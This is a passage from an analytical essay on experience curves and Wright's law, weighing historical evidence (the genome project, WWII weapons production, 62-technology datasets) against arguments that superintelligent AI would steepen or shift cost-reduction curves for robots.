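But the laboratories got there by sequencing a great deal of DNA. *The Human Genome Project* (2003), by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who helped lead the work, reports that attempts to raise output more than two or three times in a year nearly always failed. The project paid for pilot tests of new technology at a dozen centres, yet the sequencing machines its final push depended on still performed poorly for their first few months of large-scale use. These were ordinary ramp-up problems, and the project had them despite having plenty of money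 and talent.

One episode is more favourable to foresight. In February 1999, with less than 15% of the genome sequenced, the leaders of the Human Genome Project proposed to increase output about tenfold within months. The centres managed it and released a draft in June 2000. According to Collins and colleagues, the necessary advances in automation, software and instruments were by then basically in place. Preparation apparently let the centres scale up much faster than earlier experience suggested was possible, though much of it consisted of years running the process on a smaller scale.

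NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion to produce, and that a second one, made in 2003 with the methods then available, would have cost about $50 million. Some of the gap probably reflects one-off work such as mapping the genome. The rest is a rough measure of what a superior designer could have saved by starting in 1990 with the process of 2003, though the people involved did not have that foresight.

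### Paper designs and borrowed factories

Theory has a better record of predicting what people will be able to build. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's gain in speed is

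Δv = u·ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at the start and m₁ the mass once the fuel has gone. To reach 11 km/s, about the speed needed to escape the Earth, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 km/s must start 16 times as heavy as it ends. At 1 km/s the ratio is about 60,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuels without launching anything. The equation does not reveal how to build a pump or a combustion chamber that survives the fuel, let alone how to make them cheaply.

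Epoch AI admits it picked successful examples. It also complains that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how hard particular technologies would be to develop, even for very capable AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss more ambitious designs in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement. One is an artificial red blood cell that Rob Freitas worked out on paper in 1998, which would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. They call building it "another matter entirely" and say that any extremely new and complex design is almost certain to run into problems somewhere. Still, their best guess is that such engineering is mostly a matter of thinking and that testing need not take long.

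Yudkowsky and Soares's most interesting suggestion for production is to start with a factory that already works. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, build whatever protein a strand of genetic code specifies. A designer who used them would not have to develop a new assembly process, because evolution has already developed one through immense trial and error. Human designers similarly rely on an existing process when they send a new chip to an established factory. This could make B, the experience that a new product inherits from earlier ones, very large without any production by the designer. But ribosomes make only proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use proteins to build tools that handle stronger materials, then use those tools to build better ones. Each new kind of tool would involve a process that nobody had run before.

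## The case that better minds learn more from each unit

On the third view, a superior designer would still have to make things and find faults in them, but would learn more from each unit than present engineers do. People who accept this disagree about whether the advantage stays constant or grows as production increases. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, debated this in the public comments on an article by Davidson and a colleague.

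### How quickly robots could multiply

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask how fast industry could grow once AI systems and robots can do all the work of making more robots. They first estimate how long the number of robots would take to double with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labour. One method, from Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder, compares a year's output with the value of the equipment that produced it. US manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

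If the technology never improved, the robots would keep doubling at that rate. But experience should make them cheaper, and halving the cost of making a robot would let the existing robots produce new ones twice as fast. The acceleration therefore depends on how many times production must double before cost halves. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy figures for robots, so they collected some from other sectors. If cost halves every n doublings, the exponent b in Wright's law is 1/n, which gives the learning rates in the last column.

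| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve cost | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The first four rows come from Nagy and colleagues' 2013 dataset of 62 technologies. The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. From this evidence, Davidson and Hadshar judge that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

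That range makes a large difference. Suppose that robots don't wear out, that they are at first on course to double in a year, and that their growth rate rises smoothly as cost falls. The time they take to multiply by a factor R is then

t = (n/ln 2)·(1 − R^(−1/n)) years

Without learning, a thousandfold increase would take ten years. It would take 5.4 years if cost halved every five doublings, 3.9 years if it halved every three, and 1.4 years if it halved with every doubling.

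However large R is, t never exceeds n/ln 2, which is about 4.3 years when n is 3. The formula gives an infinite number of robots by that date, so something must stop the curve before then. Davidson and Hadshar meet the same problem when they extrapolate from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots made so far to the 100 trillion they think the Earth could power. Depending on n, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second, and less than a second is absurdly short for one machine to build another. They settle on days or weeks, based on a comparison with fruit flies and rats, and warn that other equipment with a slower curve could slow the growth in robots.

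### Research effort or units made?

Three rows of the table do not describe production. They come from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, who asked in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) whether a constant amount of research can keep technology improving at a constant rate. Their model is

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder as A rises. For A to grow steadily, S must grow β times as fast. This makes β the number of times research effort must double for each doubling of A. In the US economy as a whole, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while the return on each unit of research fell by about 5% a year, which puts β at 3.4.

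Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote that these rows measure research spending instead of units. They assume that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did, and consider that roughly reasonable. It may be, but the assumption leaves open whether research or building more robots lowers the cost. If research does, a data centre full of AI systems could do much more of it before anyone built more robots.

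For Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, A grew by 35% a year and the return on research fell by 7%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. A reader of the article noticed that if cost halved every 0.2 doublings of production, each doubling would cut it by 97%. The reader thought 20 to 30% was more realistic, though the source for this was an AI chatbot. Henderson's semiconductor prices, which fell by about 25% per doubling, support the reader's estimate. At that rate, cost halves every 2.4 doublings, much as in other hardware. Chips got cheaper so quickly each year largely because transistor production doubled so often.

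Davidson and Hadshar call Moore's law an outlier and leave it out of their range of one to five, so this mistake doesn't change their estimate, though it does affect how unusual chips look. Bloom and colleagues actually found that chip research had the weakest diminishing returns of any field they measured, and that its productivity fell fast only because the industry kept expanding the research so quickly.

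The figure for the whole economy is also open to dispute. A newer study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research had risen. Patents are a poor measure of falling costs, but the result makes it less certain that β reflects a growing shortage of ideas.

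### A shift or a steeper slope

The article assumes AI about as capable as the best human experts. Kokotajlo asked what would happen with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than that. He suspected that Wright's law itself would change, with fewer doublings of cumulative production needed to halve cost, because superintelligent AI would learn faster and need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience.

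Davidson guessed that such an AI might learn ten times as much from each experiment and each unit produced. He argued that this would cause a single jump when AI took over from people, after which costs would fall along the same Wright's law curve as before. If human-level minds needed 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month, superintelligence would need 10 billion.

In symbols, a designer who learns k times as much from each unit has effective experience kX instead of X:

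C(X) = C1·(kX)^(−b) = k^(−b)·C1·X^(−b)

The factor k^(−b) doesn't depend on X, so on a log-log plot the line moves down and keeps its slope. With a learning rate of 20%, k = 10 cuts cost by 52% at any volume. The designer therefore reaches a given cost about 3.3 doublings of production sooner, because 2^3.3 is about 10. With k = 1,000, the cut is 89% and the designer reaches that cost about 10 doublings sooner.

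This advantage lasts, whereas the head start B in the Stanford Research Institute's formula soon makes little difference. At unit 1,000, the designer with k = 10 still pays about half as much as everyone else.

Kokotajlo's proposal changes b. Suppose superintelligence doubles it, which turns a learning rate of 20% into one of 36%. Then

C(X) = C1·X^(−2b) = C1·(X·X)^(−b)

This is Davidson's formula with k = X. At unit 10 the designer has learned ten times as much as present engineers would have, and at unit 1,000,000 a million times as much. The table compares the resulting costs when the first unit costs present engineers 100.

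| Units made | Present engineers | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | b doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 23 | 5.2 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.014 |

Davidson thought this consequence was "kinda wild". He could see why superintelligence might learn ten times as much per unit, but not why the ratio should climb past 1,000 just because the factory had kept producing.

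A shift can also look like a steeper slope for a while. Davidson's formula applies k to every unit ever made, including those made before AI took over. With k = 10, the AI would have to go back to the old records and learn ten times as much as people did, which may be impossible if nobody recorded the relevant facts. If k = 10 applies only to new units, cost doesn't drop suddenly at the takeover. It falls by 54% over the next doubling of cumulative production, then by 28%, 23% and 22% over the following three, as the rate returns to 20%. Anyone who measured only the first two doublings would conclude that the AI had a much steeper curve.

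The disagreement matters less for forecasts about robots than the algebra suggests. In the case where cost halves every three doublings, a thousandfold increase takes 3.9 years. A tenfold gain in learning per unit, arriving all at once, would roughly double the growth rate and cut that time to 1.8 years. Doubling the slope, with no shift, would cut it to 2.1 years. The steeper slope gives faster growth than the one-time gain once the robots have multiplied tenfold, but in this calculation it never makes up for the slower growth before then.

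### Ten-year-olds and rope bridges

Kokotajlo tested the idea of a fixed ratio by considering worse learners. He imagined mediocre ten-year-olds whose wealthy parents forced them to make robots and paid for it. If learning per unit only shifted the curve, the children would face a constant penalty. They might have to make a million robots a year to match what Tesla could do at 100,000, but they would eventually match it. He found that hard to believe, and predicted that data on all car companies would show somewhat different slopes for different companies.

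Davidson agreed that the children would probably not succeed. They might never make a working robot, or might get stuck at a hugely expensive one and stop learning. But he interpreted this as a plateau, where cost stops falling, and suggested that people and superintelligence could follow the same curve until people reached their plateau, after which the AI would continue down the curve. He also accepted that car companies might have different slopes for a while, because they started from different technology or learned different amounts from each car, but he expected the slopes to converge over a long enough range.

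Kokotajlo answered that a plateau is a case where the ratio becomes extreme, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose people's costs can never fall below 10, while a superior designer starts from the same 100 but has no floor. At a 20% learning rate, the designer reaches 10 at about unit 1,280. People would never reach it however many units they made, so the designer's advantage at that cost is infinite.

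He added that the ratio is also extreme whenever engineers get right, on the first try or close to it, something that others could have reached only by trial and error. Modern engineers could use physics and precise measurements to build a rope bridge that carried a hundred men on their first attempt, while an ancient society might have needed a thousand failures. Modern food scientists could detect a poison in a new food and add a cooking step to remove it, while earlier cultures might have taken thousands of years to find a similar recipe by chance.

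Davidson liked these examples and described them as cases of learning how to learn. People had discovered the scientific method through much trial and error, and it then let them learn far more from each observation. Superintelligence might find more such methods and have an advantage of 10,000 to 1. He thought this advantage could come in one enormous jump, or gradually, which would look more like a permanently steeper curve. He also conceded that the slope might differ if curves flatten because people get worse at improving a technology as it becomes more complicated. But he thought the more usual explanation was that the work itself grows, which would affect any mind.

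Kokotajlo seemed content with that. He concluded that some combination of steeper curves and repeated one-time gains would make industry grow significantly faster, and asked Davidson to put dates on the graph.

The rope bridge is good evidence for a large k but weak evidence for a steeper slope, because saving a thousand failures on one bridge doesn't show whether the saving would be larger on the next design or after a thousand bridges. The comparison is also imagined, and Kokotajlo offered it only as a possible example. The plateau argument is stronger, because human producers' costs do level off in many industries, but a plateau may come from the limits of the technology instead of the limits of the people using it. Kokotajlo illustrated the argument with firewood, whose price he guessed had hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years, until mechanised logging. Davidson replied that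 costs level off when a technology is near its limits and research then has to find a new one, which fits the firewood case well.

Comparing car companies' learning curves would not settle the matter either. If the Boeing study was right that good preparation flattens the curve, the cleverest company might have the flattest one.

### What would have to change for the slope to change

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained the experience curve as the result of random search. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes it, people on the shop floor try new techniques and keep the ones that lower cost. The cost at any time is therefore the cost of the best technique found so far. If the cost of each new technique is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of t trials costs 1/(t + 1) on average.

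*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains intuitively why this leads to Wright's law. When the current cost is c, a random trial has a chance c of beating it, and a successful trial halves the cost on average. Each success therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage on average, but each time the cost halves, the next success takes twice as many trials. Very cheap techniques may be rarer than this. If the chance of beating a cost c is proportional to c^γ, the exponent in Wright's law is 1/γ. The learning rate is 50% when γ = 1 and about 21% when γ = 3.

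In this model, cost falls with the number of attempts to improve the process, and those attempts need not involve production. McNerney and colleagues treat cumulative production as one of several proxies for that number, along with investment, research spending and time.

Foresight fits into the model as the ability to reject a bad technique without trying it. A designer who could always do this would try only improvements. After ten trials, the cost would average about a thousandth of its starting value. Random search would need about a thousand trials to achieve the same reduction. This resembles Kokotajlo's bridge.

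Now suppose the designer always recognises an improvement but also wrongly approves one bad technique in ten. At first, improvements are common and the designer does nearly as well as before. Later, when only one candidate in a thousand is an improvement, the designer approves about a hundred bad techniques for every good one, and the factory has to try them to find the good one. From then on, the factory needs about a tenth as many trials as random search, which is Davidson's shift with k = 10. A designer who wrongly approved only one bad technique in a thousand would eventually reach k = 1,000.

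A designer with a fixed error rate therefore gets a period of very fast progress, followed by the ordinary slope at a lower cost. The slope would stay steeper only if the designer's errors kept getting rarer as the process improved. They might, because the designer would understand the process better and better. But the remaining faults would also be harder to tell apart, and which effect is stronger probably varies by industry.

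Muth's model can also produce the plateau. He assumed a fixed population of possible techniques, so the search eventually runs out of better ones and cost stops falling. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, had already distinguished applied research, which searches a given set of possibilities, from basic research, which changes the set. A superior designer who was good at basic research could restart the decline in cost each time it levelled off. Over a long period, repeated restarts might be hard to distinguish from a steeper slope.

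### Uncoupling the parts

In 2000, Auerswald and colleagues extended Muth's model to technologies with many parts that affect one another, and studied it by computer simulation. McNerney and colleagues simplified that version enough to derive the exponent mathematically. Each trial changes one randomly chosen part, which also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it. The change is kept only if the combined cost of the chosen part and its dependents falls.

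Coupling between parts makes improvement much harder. If a single part's cost has fallen to 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, and γ = 1, a random change improves it one time in ten. If three parts each cost 0.1, and changing any one of them randomly resets the costs of all three, a change succeeds only when the new costs add up to less than 0.3. This happens about once in 222 attempts.

If every change affects d parts, including the one that someone set out to change, the exponent becomes

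b = 1/(γd)

This formula doesn't include the total number of parts. A machine with a thousand parts improves slowly for longer at first than a machine with ten, but it eventually improves at the same percentage rate if its parts are no more tightly coupled. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs that might interact, but the slope depends on how many of them actually do.

Doubling b, as in the example of Kokotajlo's proposal, means halving d. With γ = 1, going from four coupled parts to two raises the learning rate from 16% to 29%. Engineers already reduce coupling. For example, giving a machine its own adjustable lighting makes its camera less dependent on the colour of the circuit board. A superior designer might do this much more thoroughly, but the gain would come from the design, so human engineers who adopted it would get the steeper curve too. The two curves would describe different designs,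 which also answers Davidson's question about why the ratio should keep growing.

Where some parts are more tightly coupled than others, the part that improves most slowly comes to dominate the total cost and sets the long-run slope. Uncoupling only the other parts doesn't change that slope. If one part dominates, costs also fall irregularly, with long periods of no progress and occasional large drops.

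Better minds might also steepen the curve by lowering γ. McNerney and colleagues write that γ reflects both the difficulty of the problem and the "collective effectiveness of inventors". They also admit that the trials in their model are random, and that an intelligent designer "should be able to do better" by using science and past designs. They did not work out how much better, or whether the improvement would change b or only the level of cost, so their model does not establish that intelligence would steepen the curve.

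Some evidence suggests that coupling slows technological improvement. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, compared 27 fields of technology, including batteries, wind power and CT scanners, whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They could not find enough engineering diagrams to measure coupling directly, so they read patents for passages where one part of a device interfered with another. They picked six words that tended to mark such passages, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", and counted them in each field's patents. Fields with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, with a p-value of 0.002.

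The correlation supports the direction of the model's prediction but does not confirm its formula. It accounts for about a third of the variation between fields. The word count is a crude measure, because inventors also use these words about problems that have nothing to do with coupling. Basnet and Magee also measured progress per year, so a field could show faster progress because more people were working on it.

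Basnet and Magee also report an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney about why some technologies are hard to uncouple. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can electrically isolate each component from the next and accept some loss of efficiency. In machines that handle a lot of power, that loss would be too large. Their parts have to match one another closely, and heat and other side effects grow with the power. To meet limits on weight and size, designers also make one part do several jobs, which couples the design further. Robots have motors, batteries and tight limits on weight, so they belong with the high-power machines. A superior designer could probably shift the curve for robots a long way, but would have less freedom to steepen it than a chip designer has.

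### What else limits learning

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people should think about the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists do for labour and capital. The marginal return is what one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei suggests looking for what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. His candidates include the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead, laws and customs, and the laws of physics.

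Amodei takes a position close to Davidson's, between the view that very capable AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He expects AI to choose experiments better and to learn more from an early round, so that the next can concentrate on the important questions. But he also expects diminishing returns, which in Davidson's formula would mean that k rises more and more slowly as the designer gets smarter.

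Amodei's evidence from biology is a useful check on Muth's assumption of random search. Major discoveries, typically new tools or techniques, come about once a year and may account for more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make most of them, often repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. This is a judgment from experience, and people who succeed repeatedly may also have had better laboratories and more money. It also concerns the invention of new methods, and workers in a factory that already has good methods may still have to find out which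 machine is drifting.

Factories face the same shortage of data. Suppose engineers want to know whether a change has raised yield from 90% to 91%, and they can only count good and bad units. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 13,500 units of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much better mind with the same counts and no other knowledge of the process would need about as many. So k depends on the mind, on how much information each unit provides, and on how much of that information today's engineers already use.

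The designer could do far better by examining the failed units. If the change was meant to remove a particular kind of crack, a few dozen failures might be enough to show whether the cracks have gone. That requires an instrument that can detect the crack and a guess about the cause, which better reasoning can improve.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around many shortages of data eventually, for example by speeding up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator for physicists. In a factory, the equivalent might be a sensor that checks every unit for a fault engineers now find only by cutting a few units open. The designer would then learn more from each unit, though so would human engineers with the same sensor.

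## Does making more units cause costs to fall?

Forecasts like Davidson and Hadshar's take a learning rate from past data and calculate how far cost will fall after a given number of doublings of production. This works only if production causes the fall. When one person practises one task, the practice does cause the improvement. Psychologists have timed people rolling cigars and reading inverted text, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) note in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that the direction of causation is clear in such experiments. An industry's price history is much weaker evidence, because price plotted against production can form a straight line on logarithmic axes even if nobody learned anything by making the product.

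### A learning curve without any learning

*How useful are learning curves, really?*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, contains an invented example in which the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years because of research done elsewhere, and nobody learns anything from making panels. Each 20% cut in price doubles sales. The industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels so far, half of them in the last two years. It sells 0.4 megawatts over the next two years and 0.8 over the two years after that, so the total rises to 0.8 and then 1.6. Cost falls by exactly 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, so the data fit Wright's law perfectly. But buying extra panels would not make them cheaper, and a government that bought them for that reason would be wasting its money.

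The slope in this example reflects how strongly buyers respond to price. If each price cut had quadrupled sales instead, the industry's learning rate would have appeared to be about 11%.

Real industries probably have some learning and some progress from elsewhere. The economist William Nordhaus modelled the mixture in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), because economists had begun to build learning curves into their models of climate policy. In the version that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer set out, cost depends on cumulative production X and also falls at a steady rate a for outside reasons:

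C = C0·X^(−b)·e^(−at)

Annual production Q rises when cost falls, and it also grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a growing population:

Q = Q0·C^(−ε)·e^(dt)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. When production grows exponentially, cumulative production grows at the same rate. Solving the two equations then gives the exponent that someone would read off the plot:

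measured exponent = (a + bd)/(aε + d)

Suppose outside progress cuts costs by 5% a year, demand grows independently by 10% a year, and the elasticity of demand is 1. If there is no learning, so that b = 0, the measured exponent is 0.33 and the apparent learning rate is 21%. If b = 0.1, the true learning rate is 7% and the apparent one is 24%, so the two industries would be hard to tell apart on the plot.

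The measured exponent equals b only when a is zero. Any outside progress makes the measured exponent too high, provided that bε is less than 1, which the model already requires for steady growth. This error remains even if buyers ignore price completely. With ε = 0, the measured exponent is b + a/d, or 0.6 in the second case, which gives an apparent learning rate of 34%. Reverse causation, in which lower cost raises production, is therefore a separate problem from leaving out other causes of progress.

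In 2012 the economist Peter Thompson reported a simulation in which cost depended only on time and on random shocks that faded slowly, and customers bought more when prices fell. Regressions of cost on experience still found an effect of experience, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer. This could happen because a lasting shock that lowers cost also raises sales, so cumulative production rises above its trend while cost is below its trend. Adding the date to the regression wouldn't remove the false effect, because the shocks are departures from the trend.

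### Why experience and time look the same

Even without such shocks, adding the date often fails. Devendra Sahal gave the reason in 1979. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at a rate μ and cumulative production rises exponentially at a rate r:

C = C0·e^(−μt)

X = X0·e^(rt)

The second equation can be rearranged to give the time, t = ln(X/X0)/r. Putting that into the first gives

C = C0·(X/X0)^(−μ/r)

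This is Wright's law with an exponent of μ/r, although nothing in the derivation connects production with cost.

Real industries fit Sahal's algebra closely. In the data Lafond and colleagues compiled for their forecasts of 51 technologies, the price of solar modules fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, the exponent they also got by fitting Wright's law directly.

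The same data show how much a learning rate can depend on the growth of the market. Geothermal electricity and wind turbines got cheaper at similar speeds, by about 5% and 4% a year. But cumulative production of wind turbines grew by about 43% a year, and that of geothermal electricity by only 5%. The exponents work out at a learning rate of 47% for geothermal and 5% for wind. Perhaps geothermal engineers really did learn nine times as much from each doubling. It seems more likely that both technologies improved at an unremarkable pace for reasons that had little to do with volume, and that wind went through many more doublings in the meantime. (The geothermal figure also depends on an estimate of production before the records begin, which matters most for products that grow slowly.)

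To separate the two causes, researchers need periods when cumulative production departs from a smooth exponential. Such periods are rare because adding up past production evens out its fluctuations. One bad year hardly changes the sum of thirty. If production grows at an average rate g and the rate fluctuates with a standard deviation σ_Q, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates by about

σ_X = σ_Q·√tanh(g/2)

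according to an approximation that Lafond and colleagues derived. For growth of 10% a year that swings by 20 percentage points, cumulative production swings by only four or five.

A regression that includes both experience and time can then attribute more of the fall in costs to one and less to the other with almost no loss of fit. The estimates become very uncertain, and small changes in the method alter them. In Papineau's 2006 study of renewable energy, for instance, adding a time trend sharply reduced the estimated effect of experience.

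### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) took another approach in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They tested how well different formulas predicted later costs from earlier ones, using the dataset that Davidson and Hadshar later drew on. It has annual figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas, in which k, m and s are constants:

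| Name | Cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | C = k·X^(−b) |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production a year earlier | Same, with the earlier X |
| Moore | Time | C = k·e^(−mt) |
| Goddard | Annual production | C = k·Q^(−s) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | C = k·X^(−b)·Q^(−s) |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | C = k·X^(−b)·e^(−mt) |

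"Moore" here means a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Goddard's formula, from the 1982 article "Debunking the learning curve", the fall comes entirely from economies of scale.

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues took every possible starting year, fitted each formula to the data up to then, and forecast costs for the years that followed. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so that being wrong by a factor of two counted equally for cheap and expensive products. They then used a statistical model to account for errors growing as forecasts reach further ahead, and for some technologies being harder to predict than others.

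Wright's law gave the best forecasts by a small margin. Moore's law did slightly worse at long range, and that difference was of borderline statistical significance. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The comparison also favoured Wright's law, because its forecasts took the level of cumulative production as given. Someone using it to forecast costs in 2035 would have to estimate that level first, whereas Moore's law requires only the date.

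Goddard's formula, which uses annual production, did worse than the rest at short range, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information that annual production lacks. However, it wasn't much worse, so economies of scale may explain a good deal of what people call learning. Nagy and colleagues had to drop the Nordhaus formula, the only one that included both experience and time, because it fitted the past well but its forecasts had large, erratic errors, as one would expect if the data cannot separate their effects.

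Lafond and colleagues got much the same result from their 51 technologies, most of them from the same database. Wright's law did slightly better, and when one formula was badly wrong, the other usually was too. They mention a 2008 comparison by Alberth in which the experience curve did vastly better than a time trend, so the near tie may depend on the data and the method.

Nagy and colleagues point out that if solar production suddenly began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict that prices also fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. Testing this requires enough products whose output did not grow exponentially, and their database didn't have enough.

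### Weapons production in the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such products in the American war effort. Military spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and production of many weapons later levelled off or fell. The correlation between cumulative production and time ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 across their three datasets. These are still high, but in earlier work on the chemical industry the correlations between similar variables were all above 0.9.

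The war also weakened the link from price to demand, because the armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting. An official review in 1943 said of war production that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940 price was one of the criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board had dropped it and cut the list to three: speed of delivery, keeping the best factories for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

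Demand depended somewhat on cost. Where two types of airplane could do the same job, the government may have preferred the cheaper one, and a firm that did well could hope for more orders. But most manufacturers were already working near full capacity, which limited how far the government could shift orders to the cheapest ones.

The first of the three datasets covers monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or product-and-factory pairs. Most are aircraft, five are types of ship, and 23 come from the Ford Motor Company archives. The second covers 523 products of every kind, with one unit cost from early in the war and one from late in it. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third consists of ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches.

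Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why wartime data are useful. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, then dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout, and plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales they lie near a straight line. Economies of scale cannot easily explain this, because hours kept falling when Ford was making fewer cars. Mishina, by contrast, found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when the company cut production, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that this finding does not hold across their data.

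Data on a single product don't separate the effects of experience and time, because both only increase. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore pooled many products whose output rose and fell at different times. They also had to estimate how much experience each producer had before the war, which is the quantity B in the Stanford Research Institute's formula. American industry had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so they assigned each model prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime production. For the P-61 fighter, of which 680 were made, this was 136 aircraft.

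Their main equation relates the change in cost over a period to the change in cumulative production:

Δln C = −a − b·Δln X

The constant a is how much cost falls each month, whatever the factory produces. The table shows the exponents converted to learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of fall due to experience | Share due to time trend |
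|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

Labour hours fell by an average of 6.6% a month, and the time trend accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that, or a third. Averaged over the three datasets, the split is about equal. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, describes it as "roughly similar proportions".

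This is good evidence that making more of something can lower its cost, but also evidence that the effect is smaller than the usual plots suggest. When total cost or price was measured instead of labour alone, each doubling of experience saved 4 to 7%, far less than the 20% people often quote.

Some of the three results are more reliable than others. The result for labour hours barely changes when each product can have its own time trend. With the same change, the effect of experience on contract prices disappears, although the estimate is so uncertain that the original figure remains possible. Different assumptions about production before the war also change the estimated shares of experience and the time trend, usually raising the time trend's share. But Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could not raise that share above about 70% without an implausible assumption.

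Cost fell steeply with experience for some products and hardly changed for others. Contract prices for the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, rose during the war. Industry had made these goods in bulk for years, so the wartime orders added few doublings of cumulative production. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one product, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer advise governments to look for a favourable history before they subsidise production to bring a cost down.

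### What "experience" and "time" stand for

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer warn that their measured effect of cumulative production includes the effects of everything that grows along with it, such as workers' learning on the job and research. A firm that expects to make 10,000 armoured cars has more reason to pay for research into a better welding method than one that expects to make 100. They could not find monthly research figures for individual products, so they could not separate the effect of research from that of learning on the job. The distinction matters for foresight because a designer might do the research without making the cars.

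The time trend is just as hard to interpret. In the labour data, it is a fall of 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, which is much faster than ordinary technical progress. The trend probably includes the effect of new buildings and machine tools, which arms makers acquired in huge quantities over those years and which would reduce labour more than total cost. It may also include what factories learned from each other. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for this by adding total war production to the equation, but found no consistent effect.

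Most wartime factories also made large numbers of a fixed design, so the results apply less well to products like chips or batteries, where new designs keep replacing old ones.

In "Rapid improvements with no commercial production", Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied technologies that had not yet reached the market, so there were no production runs to learn from. These technologies still improved significantly, which led Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer to conclude that production experience is not the main cause of progress at that stage. Lafond and colleagues also mention later work in which Magee and others found technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially. However, that work measured experience by the annual number of patents, so it is not a direct test of learning from production.

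Funk and Magee's finding is the clearest support in this literature for learning before doing, but it covers only part of what manufacturers have to learn. Researchers can improve a material in a laboratory for years without finding out what share of units from a production line would be usable.

### Batteries for electric cars

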